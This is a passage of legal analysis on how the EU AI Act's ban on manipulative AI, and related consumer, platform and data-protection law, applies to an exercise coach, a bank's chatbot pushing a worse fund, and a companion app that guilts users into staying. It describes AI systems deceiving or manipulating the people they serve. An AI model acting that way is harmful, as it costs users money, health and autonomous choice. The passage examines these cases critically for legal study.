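The table applies the elements of point (a) to an exercise coach whose goal the patient chose, a bank's chatbot that promotes the worse of two funds, and a companion app that discourages people from leaving. The assessments are inferences from the guidelines, because no authority has ruled on these examples.

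| Element | Exercise coach | Bank's chatbot | Companion app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technique | Persuasion if it is open, possibly manipulative if it secretly picks weak moments | Probably deceptive or manipulative | Probably manipulative if it uses guilt or refuses to let people go |
| Material distortion | Doubtful, since the patient wants to exercise | Likely | Possible, though one reply has a brief effect |
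| Significant harm | Unlikely, unless the patient should be resting | Doubtful for most customers | Unlikely from one reply, possible if dependence develops |
| Deciding element | Harm | Harm | Harm, and its cause |

The coach is probably lawful even if it secretly picks the moments when the patient is least likely to resist. In a similar example from the guidelines, a therapeutic chatbot uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. The European Commission considers significant harm unlikely there because the discomfort is temporary and the health benefit outweighs it. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum would object that manipulation harms people's decision-making whatever the outcome, but under the Act that harm alone is not enough for a ban. That conclusion changes if the coach pushes a patient with an inflamed joint to keep exercising. The guidelines also describe a wellbeing chatbot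 that leads users to exercise excessively without rest, which the ban covers if serious injury is foreseeable and the provider has taken no precautions.

The technique and the distortion are fairly easy to establish for the bank's chatbot, as the index-fund experiment showed, but harm is harder to establish. An investor who paid 100 into the worse fund each period ended up with about 2% less, which would be roughly €440 on savings of €20,000. If a bank misled 29% of a million such customers, about the same share as in the experiment, together they would lose nearly €130 million. The guidelines treat the number of people affected as relevant, but they also require the effect on individuals to be "material and significant in each case", so a large total may not be enough. Real funds also differ in risk and future returns, so an authority could rarely calculate the loss as exactly as the experimenters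 did.

The guidelines describe two companion apps, one outside the ban and one within it. The first makes itself appealing and keeps users more engaged, but isn't likely to cause unhealthy dependence. The second makes users emotionally dependent in a way that could lead to suicidal behaviour, which the European Commission gives as an example of psychological harm. A single manipulative reply to a goodbye is much closer to the first. In the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, the most effective reply kept people for an extra 82 seconds. Once a day for a year, that would add up to about eight hours, which is a nuisance but not obviously a significant harm. Anyone bringing a case would have to show that such replies helped to make someone dependent. For a child, point (b) would also apply, and the guidelines recommend caution where the risk is uncertain.

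### Why small and slow harms are hard to prove

The guidelines accept that psychological harm may accumulate and that addiction-like behaviour may take time to develop. But somebody still has to show a plausible link between the technique and the harm. People who are already lonely may be more likely to use a companion app heavily, so finding that heavy users are unhappy does not show that the app made them unhappy.

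Suppose switching the shoulder app to aim for renewals lowers the recovery rate from 80% to 78%. Out of every 22 patients who don't recover, 20 would not have recovered with the original version either, so no single patient could show that the switch was to blame. An authority could compare the two versions, but by the formula used earlier for comparing two messages, it would need about 6,500 patients on each to detect the difference reliably. Only the company is likely to have that data.

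The company may also never have made the comparison, if it tracks renewals but not recovery. The ban covers harm that is reasonably likely, so an authority does not have to wait for injuries. The European Commission notes that a system's opacity may affect conclusions about what caused the harm, but does not explain how much weight to give it. The app's records would help an investigator establish what technique it used, but not what happened to the patients.

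### Rules without a threshold of significant harm

Consumer law is the main alternative to the AI Act when each person loses a little. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits misleading and aggressive practices that are likely to change an average consumer's decision about a product. A company can break this rule even with accurate information if it presents that information in a misleading way. The bank's customers would probably have a stronger case under consumer law than under the AI Act. EU rules on how financial firms treat their clients could also apply.

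Article 25 of the Digital Services Act prohibits online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, again whether or not the harm is significant. The ban covers only services that spread users' content to the public, such as social networks and marketplaces. It also excludes practices that consumer or data-protection law already covers (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). The shoulder app and the bank's chatbot are not such platforms, but part of a companion app might be if users publish their own characters on it.

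Article 38 of the same Act requires very large platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to offer a version of each recommender system that does not use profiling. Profiling means automated analysis of personal data to assess or predict things about someone. This version could protect people from a feed that gradually changes their tastes, but only if they choose it.

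The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to all three cases, whatever the size of the company. Three of its rules matter most here:

- Companies generally need explicit consent to use health data, which would probably include a patient's sleep records if the app uses them to infer fatigue.
- People can object to profiling for direct marketing at any time, and the company must then stop.
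- People have a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, apart from some exceptions.

The last rule probably does little for the shoulder patient, because the timing of a reminder is hardly as significant as the refusal of a loan. Consent is more useful. The GDPR also restricts the use of data for new purposes, so a company that collected sleep data to support recovery can't simply start using it to sell renewals. The operator of the switched app may therefore be in more legal trouble for how it uses data than for manipulation. These rules may change, because a separate proposal, the Digital Omnibus, would amend the GDPR, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *EU proposal on Digital Fairness Act expected by the end of 2026*.

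### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act, which would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive with a regulation that applied directly in every member state. It is not yet law. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog reports that Parliament and the Council have yet to take positions, and that the rules would apply 12 months after they enter into force. The Commission itself could impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover for some infringements.

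The proposed EU Digital Fairness Act would extend the ban on manipulative interfaces from platforms to every business that deals with consumers online. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, welcomes its blacklist of ten practices, which includes fake notifications and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. A companion app that keeps arguing when a user says goodbye might fall under the second. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) explain in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that the proposal treats continuing to use a service as a commercial decision, so a user who stays in a conversation would be covered even without paying for anything.

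The proposal is weaker on features that encourage compulsive use. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) note in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that this proposal and another on protecting children, the KIDS Act, are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. But companies would mostly just have to let users turn off features such as streaks, autoplay and certain AI interactions. Domínguez de Olazábal, a policy adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, compares this to cookie banners. The Commission considered having such features off by default but rejected the idea, partly to avoid disrupting business models. In its consultation, 58% of those who supported EU action on addictive design wanted consumers to be able to opt in.

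Protection for vulnerable people would also have limits. Sibony and colleagues welcome the recognition that personal circumstances, and not only age or disability, can make someone vulnerable. However, the circumstances must be grave enough to impair the person's judgement, and a bad night's sleep may not qualify. The proposal would ban adverts that use profiling based on sensitive data, such as health data. It omits a broader ban on personalised adverts that exploit vulnerabilities, although the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog reports that the preferred option in the Commission's impact assessment included one.

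### California's law on companion chatbots

California took a different approach with Senate Bill 243, which came into force in January 2026. It does not ask whether a chatbot manipulates anyone. Instead it gives companies that run companion chatbots a list of duties:

- They must tell users that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person might think it was human.
- They must have and publish a procedure for handling talk of suicide or self-harm, including referral to crisis services.
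- If they know that a user is a minor, they must provide a reminder at least every three hours to take a break, and take steps to prevent sexually explicit content.
- From July 2027, they must report each year on their crisis referrals.

An inspector can check compliance with most of these duties by using the chatbot for an afternoon. People injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, so they don't have to calculate the value of a small harm. But the law excludes customer-service chatbots such as the bank's, and it doesn't prohibit a companion chatbot from begging an adult to stay. Lawmakers also dropped a provision from an earlier draft that would have required steps to prevent rewards at unpredictable intervals, which can encourage compulsive use.

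### Is the harm threshold too high?

Critics of the EU's approach can point out that most individual losses are small. The European Policy Centre's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth* cites a Commission estimate that harmful online practices cost consumers at least €7.9 billion a year. That is about €18 for each of the EU's roughly 450 million people, which an authority is unlikely to call significant harm to an individual. The DSA Observatory's *Policy Brief DFA* (2026) adds that manipulative and addictive designs wear people down and steer their goals over time, so rules aimed at individual decisions are inadequate.

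Defenders of Article 5 can reply that it is meant for the worst cases. Breaches carry the AI Act's highest fines, and the European Commission concludes that authorities should interpret the article narrowly. A lower threshold might also cover the stop-smoking chatbot, or discourage companies from offering useful reminders. On this view, consumer law should handle smaller harms. That is reasonable if authorities enforce consumer law. But Domínguez de Olazábal argues that manipulative designs have spread even though existing law often prohibits them, because regulators have to prove unfairness through complex assessments.

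### Are the terms too vague?

Developers can measure how often patients respond to a message, but they have no standard test for whether it "appreciably" impairs a decision. The AI Act also leaves "significant harm" undefined, and the guidelines repeatedly call for case-by-case assessment. This uncertainty might lead a cautious company to abandon a harmless feature, and a less scrupulous one could use it to argue that its feature is just outside the ban.

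Defenders of broad terms usually argue that lawmakers can't list every technique in advance, especially those a learning system may discover by itself. Courts have also applied similarly broad tests in consumer law for years. The guidelines give developers some practical help by recommending that they be open about how a system works, give users control and follow other relevant laws. The proposed Digital Fairness Act combines a general ban with a blacklist that the Commission could update without a new law. A company would then know that it must not send fake notifications, but it would still have to judge whether a true and friendly message sent at a patient's weakest moment was manipulative.
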